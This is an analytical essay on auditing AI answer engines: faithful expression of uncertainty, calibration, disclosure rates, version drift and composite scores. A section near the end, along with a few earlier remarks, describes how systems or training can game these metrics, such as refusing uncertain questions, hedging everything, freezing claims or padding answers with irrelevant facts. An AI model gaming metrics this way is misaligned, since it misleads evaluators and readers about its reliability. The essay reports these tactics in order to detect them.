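Published explanations of the 0.5 score are misleading. Yona and colleagues (2024) say that always answering decisively and choosing a random level of decisiveness both score 0.5. This is correct for decisive answers, but levels drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 would score about 0.67. Their 2026 paper on metacognition associates 0.5 with decisiveness that is independent of confidence, and Eikema and colleagues call 0.5 the worst case for uncorrelated hedging. Neither claim follows from the formula in general.

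A cMFG of 0.7 therefore doesn't show that readers can learn anything from a system's hedges. The tester should also report whether decisiveness rises with confidence, for example with a rank correlation. If a system hedges every claim equally, its decisiveness doesn't rise with its confidence.

Levels with few or no claims are also a problem because, as Gani and colleagues point out, the result can depend on how the software treats empty levels. Their variant, cMFG\*, averages only over the range of confidence that a model uses. Its scores aren't comparable with ordinary cMFG scores, and a narrow range makes uniform hedging look even better. For example, if confidence is spread evenly from 0.6 to 0.9, a constant decisiveness of 0.75 scores about 0.93.

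### Faithfulness and calibration

Unlike faithfulness, calibration depends on how often the claims are right. Two common measures of it are

Brier score = average of (stated confidence − outcome)²

expected calibration error = average of |stated confidence − share correct| over groups of claims with similar stated confidence

The outcome is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for a wrong one. The calibration error gives larger groups more weight. Zero is the best result on both measures.

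Suppose three systems each make ten claims, of which six are right:

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable confidence | 1.0 for all ten | 1.0 for five, 0.2 for five | 1.0 for five, 0.2 for five |
| Stated confidence | 1.0 for all ten | 0.6 for all ten | 1.0 for five, 0.2 for five |
| Faithfulness | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Calibration error | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

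System A is faithful but badly calibrated, because it repeats its four errors every time and states them confidently. System B is perfectly calibrated, since it reports 60% confidence in every claim and is right 60% of the time, but it is not faithful, because its actual confidence varies widely from claim to claim. System C, which is right about all five of its confident claims and one of the others, is both faithful and calibrated.

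Liu and colleagues calculated both calibration measures using detectable confidence, then correlated them with cMFG across tests. Only half of the 32 correlations they list are weaker than 0.25, although they say most are. Most of the stronger ones have an unexpected sign, because models tended to have higher faithfulness scores on tests where their confidence was less well calibrated.

They also report that two methods for improving calibration, SAR and FaR, reduced cMFG from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. This is weaker evidence of a conflict between calibration and faithfulness than it seems, because SAR estimates uncertainty, and much of its effect may come from changing the measure of confidence while the answers stay the same. Temperature scaling, a simpler method, raised cMFG in eight of 16 comparisons and lowered it in five. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a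 method that rewrites finished answers to match a confidence estimate, and reports substantial gains in both calibration and faithfulness.

### How faithfully models express doubt

Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2024. Given an ordinary instruction, none of the models hedged, even on questions where their repeated answers conflicted. Their scores for matching stated uncertainty to detected uncertainty ranged from 0.52 to 0.57, close to the 0.5 a model would get by always answering decisively.

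Later studies tried to improve on this. The table compares two of them with the 2024 study on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about obscure subjects:

| Study | Model | No request to hedge | Simple request | Best special method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yona and colleagues (2024) | Gemini Ultra | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Yona and colleagues (2024) | GPT-4 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
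| Liu and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o-Mini | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Eikema and colleagues | Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Eikema and colleagues | OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Eikema and colleagues | OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The special method in 2024 added worked examples of hedged and unhedged answers, which helped GPT-4 but cancelled Gemini Ultra's gain. Another instruction, to be less specific when unsure, left the scores almost unchanged. In principle it should work, because if a model's answers split between 1964 and 1966, "in the 1960s" is consistent with all of them and needs no hedge.

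Liu and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests, with ten datasets and 16 models: GPT-4o-Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and 14 open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 families. Without a request to hedge, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best of several simple requests for each dataset, they ranged from 0.50 to 0.62.

Some of the lowest results are hard to interpret. A model that never hedges should score about 0.5, but Tülu 3 70B scored 0.13 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.00 on a test of hallucination detection. One possible cause is how the scoring handles empty confidence levels.

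The MetaFaith prompt tells a model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives it examples of hedging language. With the part about self-awareness removed and the examples kept, GPT-4o-Mini still rose from 0.57 to about 0.69 on PopQA, compared with 0.75 for the full prompt. So most of its improvement seems to come from the examples of hedging.

Eikema and colleagues retrained models instead. They sampled ten answers to each question, calculated how often the others contradicted each one, and rewrote each answer with a hedge that reflected that rate. Training on these answers produced the highest scores in the table. The gains for OLMo 2 13B carried over to two other sets of questions, where the model scored 0.76 and 0.77. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points across the three sets.

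The resulting language can be odd. The mapping assigns "impossible" to confidences up to 0.1 and "almost impossible" to those up to 0.2, and these two phrases made up 54% of the retrained 13B model's hedges on PopQA. In one example, the model names a film's director and adds that it is "unlikely" he directed it. Low agreement among answers means the model can't answer reliably, which isn't evidence that the answer is false. "I don't know, but one possibility is" would be a more accurate hedge, and an encyclopedia would often do better to omit the claim.

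Only the two OLMo models score above 0.75, the score that uniform hedging would get. Their hedges vary, so they aren't hedging uniformly, but the comparison makes the improvements look less impressive. Scores for the same model also differ between studies. With no request to hedge, OLMo 2 13B scored 0.52 on PopQA in Eikema and colleagues' test and 0.32 in Liu and colleagues' test, which used different prompts and a different judge.

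In May 2026, Yona and colleagues wrote that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. They don't name the models, and the scores in the table come from models that providers have mostly replaced. The range is best read as a summary of research up to then, not as a measurement of the systems people use now.

### Whether a model's hedges have a stable meaning

A model might use "perhaps" differently from most people but still use it consistently. Readers could then learn what it means. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-32B, on 11 datasets.

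For each hedge, they averaged the model's detectable confidence over all the sentences containing it. If GPT-5's sentences with "possibly" had an average confidence of 0.7 on one dataset, they took 0.7 as the meaning of "possibly" for GPT-5 on that dataset. They then checked how well each hedge's average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge.

For GPT-5, the prediction was off by an average of 0.11 on the same dataset and 0.26 on other datasets. Across all 13 models, the errors ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 on the same dataset and from 0.12 to 0.29 on others. The same hedge might therefore signal mild doubt about trivia but serious doubt about law.

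The smaller errors within a dataset don't prove that the hedges are informative. Different hedges had similar average confidences, so guessing the model's overall average might have worked almost as well. The models' rankings of their hedges often looked more consistent across datasets because they included sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan removed those sentences, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but barely changed for Qwen3-1.7B.

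For many models, then, readers learn more from whether an answer is hedged than from which hedge it uses. This is a good reason to supplement the faithfulness score with simpler rates that only count hedges.

### Two disclosure rates

The tester chooses a threshold in advance, for example a confidence of 0.8, and treats claims below it as detectably uncertain. Two rates then describe the system's hedging:

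disclosure rate = uncertain claims with a specific marker / all uncertain claims

needless hedging rate = other claims with a specific marker / all other claims

Suppose an audit covers 200 claims, of which 50 are uncertain. If 20 of those 50 have a marker, the disclosure rate is 40%. If 15 of the other 150 have one, the needless hedging rate is 10%. The difference of 30 percentage points is a useful summary because it is zero on average for any system that hedges without regard to its confidence. For example, both rates are 100% for a system that hedges everything and 0% for one that never hedges.

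A specific marker identifies which claim is doubtful. It can be a word such as "probably", a note that sources disagree, or a competing value, as in "50,000, though other estimates give 80,000". Yona and colleagues (2024) score only explicit hedges and exclude alternatives of the form "either x or y". An audit should count these alternatives because they are more informative than "possibly". In the dam example, "about 9,000" doesn't qualify, because "about" is part of the value.

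A general disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" doesn't count towards either rate. It applies equally to the dam's capacity and its cost, so it can't help a reader decide which figure to check. If the tester counted it as a marker, both rates would rise to 100% and their difference would fall to zero. Grokipedia's label "fact-checked by Grok" also applies to every claim, although it makes them sound more certain instead of less. The tester should remove such notices before asking a judge to score decisiveness, because they may shift all the scores. A notice that identifies particular claims, such as "the death tolls in this section come from one disputed chronicle", does count.

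The threshold introduces some error. If a claim has a true confidence of 0.7, there is about a 38% chance that at least eight of ten repeated answers will agree with it, which would place it among the confident claims. These errors tend to make the two rates look more alike. The tester can reduce them by collecting more answers per question, and can also report the results without the claims closest to the threshold.

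Answers that make no claim, such as "I don't know", need to be counted separately. Yona and colleagues left them out of their 2024 scores, so a system could improve its faithfulness score by declining the questions where its uncertainty is highest. In their tests, asking for hedging raised the share of answers that made no claim from 1% to 10%.

### Whether faithful uncertainty is the right goal

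Yona and colleagues' (2026) main argument for faithful uncertainty is that it is achievable. A model may be unable to identify which of its claims are false, but to hedge faithfully it only has to detect its own uncertainty and express it.

Hedging also preserves correct answers that would be lost if a model withheld every uncertain one. Yona and colleagues compare a model that hedges well to a doctor patients trust because she distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis.

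Readers want to know whether a claim is true, not whether the system would repeat it, and a faithful hedge helps them judge truth only to the extent that the system's confidence tracks truth. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent models from being "confidently wrong". GPT-4.1, for example, had a high error rate on hard science questions where its answers mostly agreed. Yona and colleagues call the remaining errors "honest mistakes" that only better knowledge can fix. Treating them as a separate problem is reasonable, but it doesn't help a reader who relies on such a mistake. An audit should therefore report calibration alongside faithfulness wherever it has an answer key.

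Another objection is that hedges make answers less useful and that people prefer confident ones. Yona and colleagues reply that a system can flag a single date or line of code without interrupting the rest. They offer no user study of their own, although their 2024 paper cites one by Kim and colleagues suggesting that hedges can reduce over-reliance. When Liu and colleagues evaluated MetaFaith, people preferred its answers 83% of the time, but the other answers came from a model given a simpler request to hedge, so the result doesn't show that people prefer hedged answers to plain ones.

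The most serious measurement problem is that the confidence estimate may itself be wrong. Gani and colleagues compared three estimates on the same written reasoning. The first used the model's internal values, the second used its token probabilities, and the third used how often it produced a consistent step when restarted from the same point. On a set of very hard expert questions, the average confidence of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, was 0.82, 0.61 and 0.70, respectively. The decisiveness of its reasoning was 0.55, so the model seems to have hedged far too much by the first estimate and only slightly too much by the second.

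The model answered only 11% of those questions correctly, but it would have had to sound more certain on average to become more faithful by any of the three estimates. The comparison is rough because the estimates describe reasoning steps and the 11% describes final answers, but it shows how making a model more faithful can serve readers worse.

The scale of an estimate can also be arbitrary. Gani and colleagues divide their token-probability estimate by 8 and cap the result to get a number from 0 to 1. A different divisor would change every gap, and therefore the faithfulness score, even if the model stayed the same. Agreement among repeated answers is already a proportion, so it is a better match for decisiveness.

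A model may also score well without detecting its own uncertainty. Yona and colleagues warn that it could learn to hedge whenever a question mentions something obscure. A tester can check for this by comparing equally obscure subjects. If the model gives the same completion year for one little-known dam every time but different years for another, it should hedge only on the second.

### When only the hedge changes

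An update can change how certain a claim sounds even when the claim, the fact and the evidence all stay the same. Whether that is a fault depends on what happened to the system's confidence:

| Confidence, old → new | Decisiveness, old → new | Faithfulness, old → new | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 → 0.6 | 0.7 → 1.0 | 0.9 → 0.6 | the system dropped a hedge it still needed |
| 0.9 → 0.9 | 1.0 → 0.6 | 0.9 → 0.7 | the system added a needless hedge |
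| 0.6 → 1.0 | 0.7 → 1.0 | 0.9 → 1.0 | the wording followed a rise in confidence |
| 0.9 → 0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.9 → 0.5 | the system hid a new doubt |

Comparing the text would miss the last case, because the sentence is the same in both versions. The rise in confidence in the case above it isn't a disclosure failure, but it is worth checking against outside evidence. If no new evidence has appeared, the system may have become more confident in a mistake.

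Hedges vary between repeated answers, so they have a noise floor too. If a chatbot wrote "probably" in six of ten answers before an update and in two of ten afterwards, a random split of the same 20 answers would show at least as large a difference about 17% of the time. The tester should average decisiveness over more than ten answers per version and score both versions with the same judge. For a stored article, the tester can compare the wording directly. If the original model is unavailable, the tester can report that a hedge disappeared but not whether the system's confidence changed.

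None of the studies in this section tracked the hedges on the same claims through successive versions of a system. Vasilyev's month-long study of political judgments comes closer, and in it Mistral's stated confidence fell sharply. Liu and Cohan's results suggest that hedges can change meaning between releases. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash, the confidence behind each hedge became steadier across datasets, but the hedges became harder to tell apart. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of confidence across hedges fell from 22% of the average confidence to 8%.

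Retraining is a likely cause of such changes. Yona and colleagues point out that a fixed set of hedged training examples matches only what the model knew when somebody wrote them. If the model later learns a dam's completion year, training on an old example may still make it say "possibly". Eikema and colleagues derive the hedges from the model's own answers. This avoids the mismatch at first, but a developer would have to generate new examples after every substantial update.

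## Combining the measurements in one audit

All three scores should come from the same set of claims, because each depends on results from the others. To call a change unjustified, a tester must first check whether the earlier claim was right, which is part of measuring verifiability. Repeating a question to measure a system's uncertainty also shows how much its answers vary by chance, which is the noise floor for measuring drift.

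### The order of work

1. Draw the sample of claims and write down the rules. They should cover which sources count as evidence, when two claims conflict, how to count refusals, and how low confidence must be for a claim to count as uncertain.
2. Save several answers per question from each version, along with the pages they cite, the settings and the dates.
3. Hash the rules and the saved files, and get a trusted timestamp for the hashes.
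4. Compare each version with itself to find the noise floor.
5. Match the claims across versions and list those that changed.
6. Check every claim against the evidence from both dates and classify it. This includes the claims that didn't change, since some may be stale.
7. Estimate the system's confidence in each claim and compare it with the wording.
8. Publish the rules, answers, verdicts and calculations.

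The tester has to save the old version's answers while that version is still running, so this work can't wait for an update.

The audit sets its scoring rules first because scoring choices that look technical can decide the result. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, trained a small open model with five methods meant to make models more factual. None produced a substantial gain, and the scoring choices changed the results more than the methods did. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search lowered precision by about twenty points for most of the methods and changed their ranking. Replacing the judge changed up to a third of the verdicts on one test. Running the same claim extractor twice gave identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. A tester who made these choices after seeing the results could pick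 the ones that favoured a particular system.

*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) suggests choosing the number of questions with a power analysis, which calculates how large a sample must be to detect a given effect. The number of repeats depends on how much the answers vary. The framework also shows why the rules should cover refusals. Refusing to answer directly may be a fault in a customer-service chatbot but correct in a tutoring chatbot meant to let students work things out.

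The closest published model for most of this sequence is Ning and Li's *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026). They registered their plan in advance and put 400 questions to a system that searches a fixed collection of web pages. They then enlarged the collection from one part to seven, keeping the same model and settings. They saved the retrieved pages first, then two answers per question from each version, then a judge's verdicts on which answers meant the same thing, and only then opened the answer key. The judge didn't know which version had produced which answer. They kept "UNKNOWN" answers, because asking again only in those cases would have distorted the noise floor.

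Answers from different versions disagreed 21.1% of the time and answers from the same version 10.9%, an excess of 10.25 percentage points, which is half the drift statistic given earlier. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. On 40 questions, each version gave the same answer twice, but the two versions disagreed with each other. On 35 of those, none of the four answers matched the answer key, so the change couldn't affect accuracy.

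Ning and Li didn't separate justified changes from unjustified ones, and some changes were improvements. For example, the answer from the smaller collection was "UNKNOWN" for the actress who plays Jill Bigelow in *Line of Duty*, while the answer from the larger one was correct. Their public files include a program that recalculates the drift figures, but they contain only hashes of the retrieved passages, not the text. An audit of factual claims should also publish the passages where copyright allows.

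### A worked audit of 400 claims

Suppose a tester audits an answer engine in March and again in September, after an update, and matches 400 claims across the two versions. The evidence supports 312 of the March claims, refutes 20 and leaves 68 undetermined. By September, the claims have divided as follows:

| Claim in March | Changed by September | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, but the fact later changed | 12 updated | 8 stale |
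| Supported, but the sources were later revised | 5 followed the sources | 0 |
| Supported, and nothing changed | 14 unjustified drift | 273 stable |
| Refuted | 9 corrected | 11 still wrong |
| Undetermined | 10 | 58 |
| Total | 50 | 350 |

The raw change rate is 50 of 400, or 12.5%. But 26 of the 50 changes were good: 12 updates, 5 revisions and 9 corrections. Unjustified drift is possible only among the 287 claims that were right in March and whose facts and evidence stayed the same. Of these, 14 (4.9%) changed.

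The supported share falls from 78% to about 75%, assuming the undetermined claims remain undetermined. The engine gained 9 correct claims through corrections, lost 14 through drift, and lost another 8 because its answers stayed the same after the facts changed.

The 68 undetermined claims make the drift rate uncertain, since some of them may belong with the 287. The rate is lowest if the 58 unchanged claims were all right and stable and the 10 changes were all justified:

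14 / (287 + 58) = 14 / 345 = 4.1%

It is highest if none of the 58 belong in the count and all 10 changes were unjustified:

(14 + 10) / (287 + 10) = 24 / 297 = 8.1%

The tester must also subtract noise. When the tester compares two batches of answers from the March version, 3 of the 287 claims appear to have changed. Subtracting these from the observed 14 leaves 11, an excess of about 3.8 points. A gap this large would arise by chance at most about 1.3% of the time. The procedure may also miss real changes. If it catches 80% of them, the corrected rate returns to about 4.9%, because the false alarms and missed changes happen to nearly cancel.

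These figures describe only the claims in the sample. With 287 independent claims, the 95% sampling interval around 4.9% runs from roughly 3% to 8%. The audit should report both this interval and the range from 4.1% to 8.1%. They look similar, but a larger sample would narrow only the sampling interval, while better evidence would narrow the other range.

To measure disclosure, the tester uses the September answers. The engine is detectably uncertain about 60 of the 400 claims and puts a specific marker on 18 of them, a disclosure rate of 30%. It also marks 17 of the other 340, a needless hedging rate of 5%. Markers are therefore informative, since about half of the marked claims are uncertain, compared with 42 of the 365 unmarked ones (12%). But 42 of the 60 claims that needed a warning don't have one.

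Because all the scores cover the same claims, the tester can also check how many of the 14 drifted claims carried a marker in March. If the engine had marked a figure as doubtful, the later change did less harm to readers.

### Why missing evidence needs its own count

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, audited four AI systems that propose research ideas, run experiments and write up the results. By "claim drift" they mean a mismatch between a claim and the source, code or experiment behind it, instead of a change between versions. In one run, for instance, a system proposed an addition to an existing model but built a replacement for it. Their main measure is

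claim drift rate = (drifted + unverifiable) / all claims checked

They also publish the two counts separately. The table sums those counts across three research tasks. Each record pairs a claim with one kind of support, so the same claim can appear more than once.

| System | Records | Drifted | Unverifiable | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xcientist | 362 | 3 (0.8%) | 26 (7.2%) | 8.0% |
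| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 (5.7%) | 51 (41.8%) | 47.5% |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 (0.9%) | 56 (50.5%) | 51.4% |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 (5.4%) | 65 (58.6%) | 64.0% |

The audit found only one mismatch in EvoScientist's records, which is about the same mismatch rate as Xcientist's. But EvoScientist's combined rate is slightly higher than AI-Scientist-v2's and more than six times Xcientist's. In one part of the audit, InternAgent-1.5 had a claim drift rate of 100% with no known mismatches, because all 16 records were unverifiable.

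Wang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra search the web for more evidence on all 198 unverifiable records. It classed 135 as supported and 35 as drifted, and left 28 unresolved. Counting every unverifiable record as drifted would have been wrong at least two thirds of the time, but ignoring them would have missed twice as many mismatches as the 17 in the original audit. The review raised the number of known mismatches for EvoScientist from one to nine.

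These verdicts are uncertain. When people reviewed 20 selected records, they kept 14 of the automated labels and changed the other six to "supported". Wang and colleagues also built Xcientist, whose record format suits this kind of audit. They acknowledge that most of its advantage comes from fewer unverifiable claims.

In the audit of 400 claims, adding the 14 unjustified changes to the 10 undetermined ones would create the same problem.

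### Whether to publish a single score

A combined score is easier to use. Somebody choosing between two systems has to weigh the results somehow, and will do it informally if the auditor doesn't do it openly. Saisana and Tarantola (2002), who reviewed similar indices for comparing countries, list public interest and easy comparison among their advantages. They also warn that a poorly built index can mislead and that choosing its parts involves judgement.

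The engine from the worked audit can be compared with an invented rival. Stability here is 1 minus the rate of unjustified drift, and disclosure is the disclosure rate minus the needless hedging rate:

| | Audited engine | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable share | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Stability | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Disclosure | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Plain average | 0.677 | 0.700 |
| Average with stability counted twice | 0.745 | 0.725 |

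The rival scores higher on the plain average but lower if stability counts twice. Measurement can't determine which weighting is right. A school that wants the same core explanation every year might prefer to count stability twice, while a newsroom that checks every figure itself might care more about warnings.

Equal weights don't give the parts equal influence either. If the audited engine's drift doubled from 5% to 10%, its plain average would fall by less than two points, and a five-point improvement in disclosure would offset this. Multiplying the three parts and taking the cube root makes a weak part count for more. By this formula, the audited engine scores 0.58 and the rival 0.70. But choosing this formula also means deciding how much strength in one part should make up for weakness in another.

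The case against publishing only a combined score is therefore stronger. Saisana and Tarantola recommend reading an index together with its parts and testing how much it changes when it is built differently. An auditor who wants a combined score could print it beside the three separate scores and show whether the ranking holds under other reasonable weights. A buyer may not need a combined score. A library, for example, could require drift below 2% and disclosure above 50%, and reject any system that fails either test.

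### Raising a score without improving the system

Operators who know the scoring rules can improve their results without improving the system. The first column of this table lists some ways to do it, with figures from the worked audit:

| Tactic | Score that improves | Figure that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Never update a claim | drift falls from 4.9% to 0% | stale claims rise from 8 to 20, corrections fall from 9 to 0 |
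| Leave out the 68 undetermined claims | supported share in March rises from 78% to 94% | the number of claims falls from 400 to 332 |
| Write "in the 1960s" instead of "in 1964" | fewer claims are refuted | more claims become less specific |
| Hedge every claim | disclosure rises from 30% to 100% | needless hedging rises from 5% to 100% |
| Store one answer and repeat it | detectable uncertainty disappears | answers to paraphrases disagree, calibration stays poor |

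Freezing every claim would also leave the share of supported claims at 72% in September instead of 75%, because 25 claims would have become outdated.

Training can produce some of these tactics unintentionally. In tests by Amatya and colleagues, a method called FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the original model, but its answers averaged 0.6 claims, compared with 27.6 for the original model. Another method, FLAME, raised the share of correct answers among the questions it attempted from 18.1% to 21.5% by declining more questions. Its accuracy over all questions fell from 3.4% to 3.2%.

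The way a scorer treats answers without claims can affect the result more than the model's behavior does. On a set of general instructions, FAITH's precision was 10.1% when the scorer counted these answers as zero and 78.1% when it left them out.

A system can also pad its answers with claims that are true but irrelevant. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), which introduced one of the five methods, reports that this happened when training rewarded only precision. Precision rose by 24.7 points, but the trained model's answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's. Adding a reward for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4% and kept nearly all of the gain in precision.

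Amatya and colleagues found such filler in about two fifths of the long answers. Removing it lowered precision by 4 to 15 points, but the true effect is probably smaller, because only 55% of the claims removed by the flagging model were actually irrelevant. They recommend publishing claim counts, refusal rates and scores that take relevance into account.

*Design Sketches* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, makes similar suggestions for tools that rate public figures and AI systems. It proposes "counter-metrics" that record who deletes old statements and who says anything interesting, and penalties for hedging that hides what a system is committing to. It also suggests changing the tests periodically so that developers can't tune their systems to them.

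Replacing every question would make drift impossible to measure, so an auditor could keep half of them and replace the other half each round. As with the secret prompts for detecting model changes, a gap between the scores on two equally hard halves could reveal that a system was tuned to the repeated questions.

### Who could run such audits

Operators have the best access. They can rerun an old model, keep the search results behind each answer and look up which version produced it. By contrast, no provider in the Silent Updates Scorecard let outsiders confirm that an answer came from the evaluated version. But operators also benefit from good scores, so someone else must be able to check their work.

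Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) proposes that independent evaluators publish regular reports on AI truthfulness. The reports would give the shares of statements that are clearly true, debatable and clearly false, how often a system contradicts itself when talking to different audiences, and whether it becomes more evasive on subjects where its developer has a commercial interest. To increase trust, Forethought would like institutions with different political affiliations to check such work. If the records are published, several of these institutions could classify the same 50 changes and report where they disagree. This would be especially useful for an encyclopedia like Grokipedia.

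The 2025 proposals include a public set of tests for "epistemic virtue", meaning qualities such as calibration, clarity and resistance to flattery, with rankings that journalists can use. One test would extract every claim a careful reader could attribute to a model and score each against sources, much like the verifiability measurement. None of the listed tests compares successive versions of a system, so an auditor would have to add the drift measurement.

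Forethought also proposes provenance tracing, which would let a reader open any claim and follow its citations back to the original data. The software would split documents into claims, look for circular citations, and store assessments of common sources in a public database with a version history. A tester could see from that history when the evidence behind a claim changed, which might resolve many of the 68 undetermined claims. Readers would put little trust in answers without sources, so operators would have a reason to cite sources.

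Forethought notes that provenance tracing can accumulate errors when language models process one another's output, and that it may become useful only once it covers a great deal of material. That makes it hard to start, but an auditor could begin with the sources for a few hundred sampled claims, few enough for a person to check the links by hand.

Cost is probably a smaller obstacle. Forethought estimated in 2025 that assessing one person's public statements would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars. A full audit would cost more because it needs repeated answers and human review. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that building good tools of this kind will eventually stop being the hard part. The social problems may last longer, since few people look up such ratings and a company with a bad score may attack the auditor or sue. Forethought recommends publishing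 the full method and presenting the ratings as the method's output, which is easier if the auditor set the rules before seeing any answers.
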